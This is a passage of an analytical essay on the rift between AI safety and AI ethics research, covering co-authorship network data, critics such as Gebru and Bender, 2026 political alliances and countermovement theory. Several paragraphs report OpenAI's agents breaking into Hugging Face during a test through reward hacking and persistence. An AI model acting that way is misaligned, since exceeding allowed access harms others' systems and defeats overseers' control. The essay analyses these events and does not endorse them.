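The largest study of how far apart the two fields are, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines who collaborates with whom. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "predictive policing" for ethics, and had a language model check that ethics or safety was each paper's main subject. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, 2,874 contained only safety keywords and 609 contained both.

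They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a group of four safety researchers and four ethics researchers, for example, ten pairs might have written a paper together: five within safety, three within ethics, and two across the fields. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same field, so homophily is 80%. Eight people can form 28 pairs, 12 of them within the same field, so we would expect about 43% if they chose coauthors at random.

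Homophily was 83.1% in the real network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers each. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests it would have been about 51% if people had ignored the boundary between the fields. The separation is therefore too large for chance to explain.

It is less clear how Roytburg and Miller sorted the authors. They classed 51% as "mixed", meaning that their papers contained keywords from both fields. By that definition, a purely safety author could never have written a paper with a purely ethics author, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Yet about 17% of the links in the network cross between the fields. They must have used a looser rule to sort people for this calculation, but they don't describe that rule. A different rule might have given a noticeably different percentage.

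Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared in 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. They concluded that cooperation depends on a handful of people and could easily collapse. They also claim that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between ethics and safety, though their detailed results are about authors.

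But they also ran a check that weakens this conclusion. When they kept the network the same and assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the best-connected 5% still appeared in 86.4% of the chains. The 88.1% therefore mostly reflects academic publishing in general, where some senior academics write papers with dozens of people and so connect almost any two groups.

They also measured how often two researchers could be linked through at most five co-authorship steps. A safety researcher could be linked to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which supports the claim of a divide. But two ethics researchers could be linked in only 15.0% of cases, slightly less often than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, probably because AI ethics draws on so many disciplines. This complicates the idea of two tight-knit camps.

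Separate co-authorship also isn't evidence of hostility, since people tend to write with colleagues who work nearby, know the same methods and attend the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that researchers may still read and use work from the other field. Their result fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that researchers in each field mostly ignore the other in their papers.

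Roytburg and Miller also combined all six years into one network. The 83.1% figure could come from a gap that narrowed steadily after 2022 or from one that widened, so their study can't show whether relations improved.

### Attempts at cooperation

Bristow and colleagues focused more on how the two groups might get along. They argued in 2024 that opinions about AI are too varied to fit into two camps, but that the idea of two camps is still harmful. A safety researcher who thinks the critics are right about exploited workers may keep quiet, wrongly believing that no colleague agrees. If enough people do this, both camps look more uniform than they are.

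Bristow and colleagues proposed that people say publicly when they agree with the other side. This takes little effort, and agreement is more persuasive when it comes from someone unexpected. If Gebru said that a shutdown problem deserved funding, she would probably change more minds in AI ethics than another essay by Bostrom would. Bristow and colleagues also proposed testing disputed claims where possible, as Hoes and Gilardi later did with one version of the distraction argument. Another suggestion was to give different concerns to different teams within one organisation. That might reduce arguments over whose concern is legitimate, but somebody would still have to decide how large each team should be.

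Roytburg and Miller addressed their paper to members of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They praised the association for including both subjects in its name, but observed that its calls for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They suggested joint sessions with reviewers from both fields. They also wanted tests that cover both fields' concerns at once, for instance by requiring a model to resist attempts to trick it into giving dangerous answers and also to treat different groups of people fairly. Without the fairness requirement, a developer could pass by making the model refuse too much, and the refusals might mostly affect one group.

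The Bletchley Park summit led to more substantial cooperation on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025 with Bengio as chair. Its contributors disagreed sharply about extinction. They included Kapoor and Narayanan, who had called the pause letter that Bengio signed a distraction, and Emma Strubell, whose estimate of the carbon emissions from training AI models had been cited in "Stochastic Parrots". Roytburg and Miller criticised the report for largely neglecting bias and fairness. This seems harsh, because it has a section on bias, although most of it is about other things.

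### How the critics responded to the events of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace this work. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. This was less than the 2023 letter had demanded, but the request came from inside the companies, and Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed.

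One signatory, Laura Weidinger, had a background in present harms. She was the lead author of a 2021 paper on the ethical and social risks of language models, which the pause letter had cited alongside "Stochastic Parrots". She commented that if AI really would be as transformational as electricity, society should introduce it deliberately, and that "a mindless race" stood in the way. Gebru and Bender do not appear, from the news coverage, to have replied to the statement directly.

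They did comment on the wider debate, which had become much louder after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, Gebru repeated the distraction argument and said that stories about extinction can also draw attention away from human responsibility, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026). She added a newer concern in a CNN interview, saying that once governments treat AI mainly as a matter of national security, they can take decisions about it out of public debate, according to Fakti's summary, *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. Cremer and Kemp, who were on the other side of the argument about extinction, had feared something similar in 2021.

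Bender was blunter. When El Español asked her in November whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she said yes (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026). In her view, people who say AI will kill everyone and people who say it will solve every problem are telling the same story, since both claim that all-powerful machines are inevitable and nearly here. She called that story a fantasy meant to make people buy the technology as soon as possible.

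Bender has a point about the shared assumption, but the break-in at Hugging Face didn't depend on it. Someone could agree with her that nobody is about to build a godlike AI and still want to know why a company couldn't contain its own software during a test.

The columnist Parmy Olson took the break-in seriously while sharing the critics' main concern. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents as a civilisation whose members formed a "conspiracy" and "sacrificed" themselves. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that such language draws attention away from OpenAI, which had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had made the same argument in a 2023 statement, writing that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems and "not with the artifacts".

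Olson preferred OpenAI's own explanation, which was that the agents had engaged in reward hacking and had been extremely persistent. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, and safety researchers have warned about it since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. Olson's account therefore overlaps with the safety researchers' account. OpenAI was responsible for the break-in, which was also the kind of failure safety researchers had predicted.

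Some critics had already begun to make objections that did not depend on what AI can do. Early in the year, before the break-in, Salvaggio (2026) admitted in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that the newest systems were real improvements and could keep rewriting code until it worked. He thought the critics' concerns about bias, accountability and inefficiency remained, and that groups of interacting agents made them worse. This position is easier to defend than one that depends on the systems being useless. It also removes one reason for dismissing the safety researchers, because a system that can carry out long tasks can carry out harmful ones.

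In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition can make serious harms more likely, but did not trust AI companies to restrain themselves. He noted that Amodei's worries had not been enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of his company to banking supervision. Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The two disagree about how to control AI companies, and many people in AI safety would side with Karpf.

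### New allies on the left

The clearest change in 2026 was in politics, though in the spring a lasting alliance between campaigners on present harms and people worried about extinction still looked unlikely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and protect people from higher electricity bills. Sanders talked at length about existential risk when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim called AI safety a "very junior partner" in this movement, because environmental groups and trade unions have far more members and would win if their demands conflicted with those of AI safety groups. One of Sanders's advisers had also accused established AI safety groups of "coziness" with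 AI development.

By September the alliance looked stronger. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said the left had got over its long-standing distrust of safety researchers, whom it had seen as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. She gave Sanders most of the credit, and thought public anger about data centres had merged with alarm about the Hugging Face break-in. That month the left-wing magazine The Nation ran an article titled *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Five years earlier, Torres had published the first major attack on longtermism in Current Affairs, another left-wing magazine.

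Some academics who are sceptical of the technology industry also took the danger seriously. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan, who wrote a book against the "cult of technology", guessed in an interview with the local radio station WEMU that AI could already cause a disaster that harms tens or hundreds of thousands of people (*W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity*, 2026). He thought a disaster that harms billions might be only months or years away, but doubted that AI could easily kill everyone. His view belongs to neither camp, and it would support much of what both want.

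None of this measures opinion on the left as a whole. Sun was giving her impression of a few hectic weeks, and one article doesn't show what a magazine's readers think. It is also unclear how many of the new allies cared about extinction and how many had found another reason to oppose companies they already disliked. An alliance with the second group might end if safety researchers supported a company's proposal, or if a union wanted a law that did nothing about loss of control.

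Gebru was one of four winners of the 2026 Right Livelihood Award, announced on 30 September (Mellor, 2026). The new alliance did not persuade her. In September she complained that politicians were acting on AI companies' press releases without consulting expert mathematicians, and that the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Sanders was getting shorter, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*. Bender and Hanna made a similar complaint about the Democratic Party after the November elections. According to the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, voters had rejected data centres and politicians who promoted AI, yet leading Democrats had responded by drawing closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters.

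## Is opposition the natural result of influence?

Some effective altruists think that critics like Gebru and Bender were bound to appear. In the 2023 discussion of hostile press coverage, one of them wrote that if you have a lot of influence, "articles like this are inevitable". The same person thought the most natural precedent for effective altruism was the Freemasons, "and people hated them". If this is right, AI safety attracted the criticism of 2022 because it was successful, and would have done so whatever its ideas were.

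AI safety's growing influence partly explains the criticism, but it explains the timing better than the content. AI safety gained influence shortly before the criticism spread, and sociologists have found that successful movements often provoke organised opposition. However, several of the best-known critics had more to lose from the movement's power than to gain by attacking it.

### How much influence did AI safety have in 2022?

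AI safety had a great deal of money behind it. By 2021, donors had pledged $46 billion to effective altruism's causes, of which AI was one of the largest. In 2022, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund began making grants to longtermist organisations, researchers and media projects. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, cites this money as part of the reason the AI safety community's ideas entered the mainstream that year.

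Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know how the community gained and kept its authority. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning that its members share both values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities:

1. Building a community online, through web forums and career advice.
2. Forecasting when AI will reach certain capabilities.
3. Research on AI safety.
4. Competitions with cash prizes.

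These activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted on the community's forums. A forecast that transformative AI is near gives such a student a reason to change careers, and some who do will write the next papers and forecasts. Since members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, Ahmed and colleagues expect the community to keep influencing debates about AI.

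Their paper came out in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that was critical of the AI industry. In *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. But people closer to AI safety describe the field in similar terms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and in doing so perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

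The AI safety community also had people inside the most important laboratories. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Alexander asks readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which people from Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. He thinks AI safety works like this, because two of its biggest teams are at DeepMind and OpenAI. This gave safety researchers access to the companies, though not necessarily the power to direct them. Piper noted in August 2022 that fewer AI laboratories had teams working on alignment than on AI ethics, so AI ethics was still more established in this respect.

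Influence over governments mostly came later. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, found that AI safety depended on a single donor until around 2023, when government money overtook philanthropy. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, among other countries, began to fund it. The same analysis shows that money is an imperfect measure of influence. Interpretability had received only about $1 million in grants but attracted around 37 times as much scientific attention as that amount would predict, while governance had more funding than its publications would suggest.

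At the time of Gebru's essay, AI safety had rich donors, a steady supply of recruits, colleagues in two leading laboratories and a bestselling philosopher, but it did not yet have much influence on law.

### When do movements provoke countermovements?

Sociologists call a movement that organises against an earlier one a countermovement. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) quotes David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's 1996 definition of countermovements as networks of people and organisations that "share many of the same objects of concern" as the movements they oppose. They make competing demands of the government and compete for the attention of the media and the public.

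Meyer and Staggenborg expected a countermovement to form when the original movement shows signs of success and threatens some group's interests, and its opponents can find political allies. Corredor sets stricter conditions in *Unpacking “Gender Ideology” and the Global Right’s Antigender Countermovement* (2019). The original movement must challenge existing power arrangements, the group that feels threatened must be privileged, and opponents need resources as well as allies.

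Corredor applies these conditions to campaigns against what their supporters call "gender ideology". In the early 1990s, feminist and LGBTQ networks won several victories at United Nations conferences, including recognition of women's rights as human rights. The Vatican saw the new understanding of gender as a threat to the family, and it had the authority and organisation to respond. By 2001 the Pope was warning against "ideologies" of gender. Evangelical churches and right-wing politicians later adopted the same language, and in 2016 some of them used it to campaign against Colombia's peace agreement.

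The American conflict over abortion provides better evidence that success itself can provoke opponents, because each side has won a major victory. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (Staggenborg, 2024) describes the aftermath of both. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion throughout the country in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, opponents of abortion had the most reason to mobilise. They tried to amend the constitution, fought in state legislatures and blockaded clinics. After the court overturned *Roe* in 2022, supporters of abortion rights mobilised and won a series of state votes, including one in Kansas. The two movements and their beliefs were much the same in both periods, so the change in which side was winning is a good explanation for why the momentum shifted.

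Activists seem to understand this. In 1992 the US Supreme Court kept the core of *Roe* but allowed states to impose restrictions such as a 24-hour waiting period. Both sides eagerly claimed to have lost, which Staggenborg attributes to the fact that a threat helps rouse supporters.

These cases also show that the theory predicts little about when opposition will begin, which can be before a movement's main victory or long after it. Opponents of abortion had begun to organise before *Roe*, when several states reformed their laws and a clinic opened in New York in 1970. The first large French protests that Corredor mentions came about two decades after the UN conferences.

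### Do the conditions fit the critics of 2022?

The condition about success fits fairly well. In August 2022, MacAskill's publicity campaign brought longtermism to readers who had never heard of it, and raising an issue's public profile is one of the successes Meyer and Staggenborg had in mind. But Torres had already published two major attacks in 2021. A defender of the theory can point out that Torres and other insiders knew about the movement's money and ambitions well before the public did. That is probably true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an outsider can't easily tell when an insider noticed them.

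The critics had allies, too. Large American foundations paid for Gebru's institute, and several magazines were willing to publish her or Torres. Cremer and Kemp had less protection, because their field depended on the donors they were criticising. Several people who agreed with the criticism kept quiet, as the theory predicts they will if they can't find support elsewhere.

The theory's condition about threatened interests fits some of the critics poorly. AI ethics researchers could reasonably fear that AI safety would take their funding, their audience and their role in advising governments. But Cremer worked at an institute devoted to existential risk, and Torres had been a longtermist. Their careers would have gone more smoothly if they had praised the movement. Three of the six best-known critics in 2022, Cremer, Torres and Kemp, had a professional interest in the success of the field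 they attacked.

If we rescued the theory by counting moral convictions as interests, its condition could never fail, because anyone who objects to anything would have a threatened interest. Cremer's would be a more democratic field, and Torres's would be the welfare of people alive today. Even sympathetic sociologists have complained that a related idea, "political opportunity", is in danger of expanding to include everything around a movement.

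Corredor's version fits even worse. In her account, a movement challenges the powerful and the powerful fight back, but neither group here looks much like an established power defending itself. In 2022 effective altruists had the support of billionaires, while Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at one of the world's largest companies and thought that they were the ones challenging the powerful. Safety researchers could answer that they were trying to restrain the same companies, and that AI ethics had more laboratory teams and older foundations behind it.

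The critics of 2022 were also probably not a countermovement. They published essays, mostly as individuals, and made few demands of governments. AI ethics was a research field with its own aims, and it would have existed even if nobody had worried about extinction. The criticism looked more like a countermovement in autumn 2023, when trade unions and other groups joined a protest letter about the British summit.

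The theory fits the companies that later fought regulation much better. Brulle and Aronczyk cite Gale's observation that countermovements typically represent economic interests that a movement directly challenges, as happened when campaigners tried to limit the use of fossil fuels. AI safety posed little direct challenge to economic interests in 2022. Two years later, its supporters promoted the California bill on catastrophic risks, which OpenAI opposed. An effective altruist who predicted in 2022 that success would bring enemies would have been right about OpenAI, even though the movement had helped to fund it.

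### What do the other explanations predict?

There are at least five other explanations for the criticism. Each suggests when the criticism should have grown, who should have objected, and to what.

| Explanation | When criticism should grow | Who should object | What they should object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movement's influence | After it gains money, staff or publicity | People whose interests it threatens | Its power, if anything in particular |
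| Competition for attention | When attention moves to extinction | People who work on present harms | Lost attention, money and political will |
| The content of longtermism | When more people learn what it says | People who reject its moral premises | How it ranks people alive today |
| Past treatment of AI ethics researchers | After Google forced out Gebru in December 2020 | Those researchers and their supporters | AI companies, and anyone close to them |
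| The FTX scandal | After 11 November 2022 | Journalists and the public | The movement's donors and its judgement |
| Advances in language models | After GPT-3 in 2020, and again after ChatGPT | People who study language or AI | Exaggerated claims about what AI can do |

The criticism began before FTX collapsed. Torres, Cremer and Kemp had all published by the end of 2021, and the hostile reviews of MacAskill's book came out almost three months before the bankruptcy. The scandal gave Gebru an occasion for her Wired essay and surely brought her more readers. It may also have made criticism safer, because FTX could no longer withdraw anyone's grant.

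Longtermism's content can't explain the timing by itself either. Bostrom published his calculation of 10¹⁶ future lives in 2013, eight years before Torres attacked it in Current Affairs. Torres had known the arguments for some time as a supporter, so learning about them was not enough to prompt the criticism. Content and influence together explain the timing better, because a philosopher who could ignore a strange argument in an academic journal has more reason to answer it once people with billions of dollars are acting on it.

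Competition for attention is the explanation closest to the distraction argument, which Piper summarised in 2022. It has the oldest support, since Crawford was calling superintelligence a distraction in 2016. It also fits what Häggström found. He had expected both fields to accuse each other of taking all the attention, and was surprised that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. On the safety side he found little beyond an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and a comment by Hinton that machines replacing humanity would be a more serious threat than discrimination. If the two fields share a fixed amount of attention, the one losing its share has more reason to complain. Safety was growing much faster in conference papers, so we should expect more complaints from ethics.

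Häggström points out that the total amount of attention may not be fixed. Interest in AI safety could make more people care about the effects of AI in general, and some of that new attention would go to AI ethics. Researchers who wrongly believed they were losing out might still complain, so the complaints are not evidence of a real loss. Competition also can't explain the criticism from Crary, who has no AI research programme to protect. Gebru was still making the distraction argument in 2026, three years after the Ford Foundation increased its support for her institute.

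Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell explains why they distrust companies that say they care about safety. It less clearly explains why Gebru turned against effective altruists, who did not run Google and had no known part in her dismissal. She did not name the movement until almost two years later, in Wired. Her opposition probably stems from the movement's funding of OpenAI and Anthropic, because a researcher who lost her job for warning about language models is likely to scrutinize the people who funded companies that build them. This explanation does not apply to Torres or Cremer.

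Better language models are the best explanation for Bender's criticism, since she is a linguist who objected to claims that these systems understand language. If they were behind the wider criticism too, we would expect much more of it after ChatGPT, and there was more in 2023. But GPT-4 and two open letters also came out that spring, drawing attention to extinction and making AI safety far more influential. Competition for attention, influence and better language models all predict a surge at that point, so we can't tell from the surge which of them was responsible.

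The events of 2022 are easier to separate because the three shocks came months apart. In June, the LaMDA episode led critics to object to hype, but they said very little about AI safety or longtermism. In August, MacAskill's book publicized longtermism at a time when there was no comparable news about language models, and critics objected to its moral philosophy. After FTX failed in November, critics turned to effective altruism's money and what it paid for. Each time, they responded to what had just happened. If they had been reacting only to the movement's growing power, their complaints would probably have changed less.

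Three events are too few to answer the question, and they overlap. Torres's review in August repeated much of what Torres had written in 2021, and Gebru's essay in November covered language models and present harms as well as donors. A book campaign on that scale also gets all kinds of reviews, including glowing ones like Burkeman's. But the sequence suggests that influence helped determine how many people wanted to read and publish criticism, and that what the critics said depended on the ideas and events of the moment.

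One of the effective altruists in the 2023 discussion made a similar point. They agreed that influence makes negative articles inevitable, but thought the movement was getting a particularly bad kind. They wrote that politicians like Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, criticize the financier George Soros, while the Financial Times and Politico praise him. Orbán took no interest in effective altruism, but Politico was already publishing scathing pieces about it. Soros and the movement both had money and influence, but different critics. The commenter also thought effective altruists could have done more about their reputation, and noted that the Centre for Effective Altruism had no head of communications until September 2022. Better public relations might not have changed Gebru's mind, but it is hard to call bad coverage inevitable if nobody had been working to prevent it.

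Many critics also object to influence itself. Cremer and Kemp complained that a few donors had too much control over research on existential risk, and Gebru complained that rich people were deciding what AI researchers study. Anyone who replies that criticism comes with power accepts their premise that effective altruism is powerful. If the movement had had no money, these criticisms would have been untrue and would have disappeared.

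### Does influence always meet opposition?

A list of influential movements that met opposition can't show that influence makes opposition inevitable. Sociologists who study countermovements naturally choose movements that have them, such as feminism, environmentalism and the two sides of the abortion conflict, so we can't learn from their cases how often a movement succeeds without one.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of influential agendas that met organised opposition with those that did not. Asteroid defence, which is part of the study of existential risk, is a plausible example of one that did not. NASA has run a programme to find dangerous asteroids since the 1990s, with money and instructions from Congress, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to change its orbit. No well-known movement opposes this work. Its critics have included the astronomer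 Carl Sagan, who worried that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. But his concern was with deflection, and he did not want astronomers to stop looking for asteroids.

Like supporters of AI safety, supporters of asteroid defence worry about an event that might kill everyone, has never happened to our species and is rarely on most people's minds. They have also persuaded a government to pay for precautions, which supporters of AI safety had hardly done by 2022.

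The differences suggest that influence provokes opposition only under certain conditions. Hardly anyone loses money or status when NASA finds an asteroid, and no rival group of researchers studies the harm asteroids are doing now. The physics is settled enough that people rarely dispute that large impacts are possible. People can also want to avoid an impact without caring about those who will live a billion years from now. AI safety differs in all these respects, since its funders helped build the AI industry, its central forecasts are disputed, and many of its supporters defended it with a controversial moral theory.

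The example of asteroid defence suggests that opposition isn't inevitable, though a single case can't prove much. Asteroid defence may be too small to bother anyone, and opponents would soon appear if NASA wanted a tenth of the federal budget for it. To attract opposition, a movement probably needs both influence and something people object to, such as its cost, ideas, allies or effect on other people's work.

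Influence also doesn't determine how long the opposition lasts. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew sudden attention to guns. Gun rights groups had more stable revenue, so they depended much less on the news and kept growing for longer. If the dispute over AI works the same way, foundation grants to groups like Gebru's may affect the opposition's future more than AI safety's power does.

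### Can a predictable criticism be right?

If opposition were inevitable, it would be a mistake to infer from the existence of hostile articles that AI safety had done something wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95% of influential movements with a serious flaw attract such articles, and so do 90% of those without one. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that AI safety had a serious flaw should raise that only to about 51%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), after learning that hostile articles exist.

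This is the sound part of the effective altruists' argument, but it applies only to people who haven't read the articles. Those who have can check the critic's claims. Gebru was right about who funded Anthropic in its early days, whatever her reasons for writing about it. She had much less evidence that the movement was responsible for the race to build larger models, and that evidence would be no stronger if effective altruism had been poor and obscure.

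People on both sides of the dispute try to explain why their opponents hold their views when they could be answering their arguments. Häggström sets out the case for existential risk, then uses psychology to explain why AI ethicists reject it. He says that they rarely explain what is wrong with the case, and that the explanations he has seen tend to fail. He is right to give his arguments first. But there may be better replies than the ones he has heard, and we can't learn how large a risk is from the psychology of the people who dismiss it. Some critics do the same when they attribute the fear of extinction to billionaires' money. Ahmed and colleagues say that understanding the AI safety community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. Understanding the culture can help a reader decide which claims to check first, but it doesn't replace checking them.

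Anyone who knew how much of the movement's money came from a few people could have predicted Cremer's warning about relying on technology billionaires. The warning was still good advice, but an effective altruist who saw it as merely a result of the movement's success would have had no reason to follow it.
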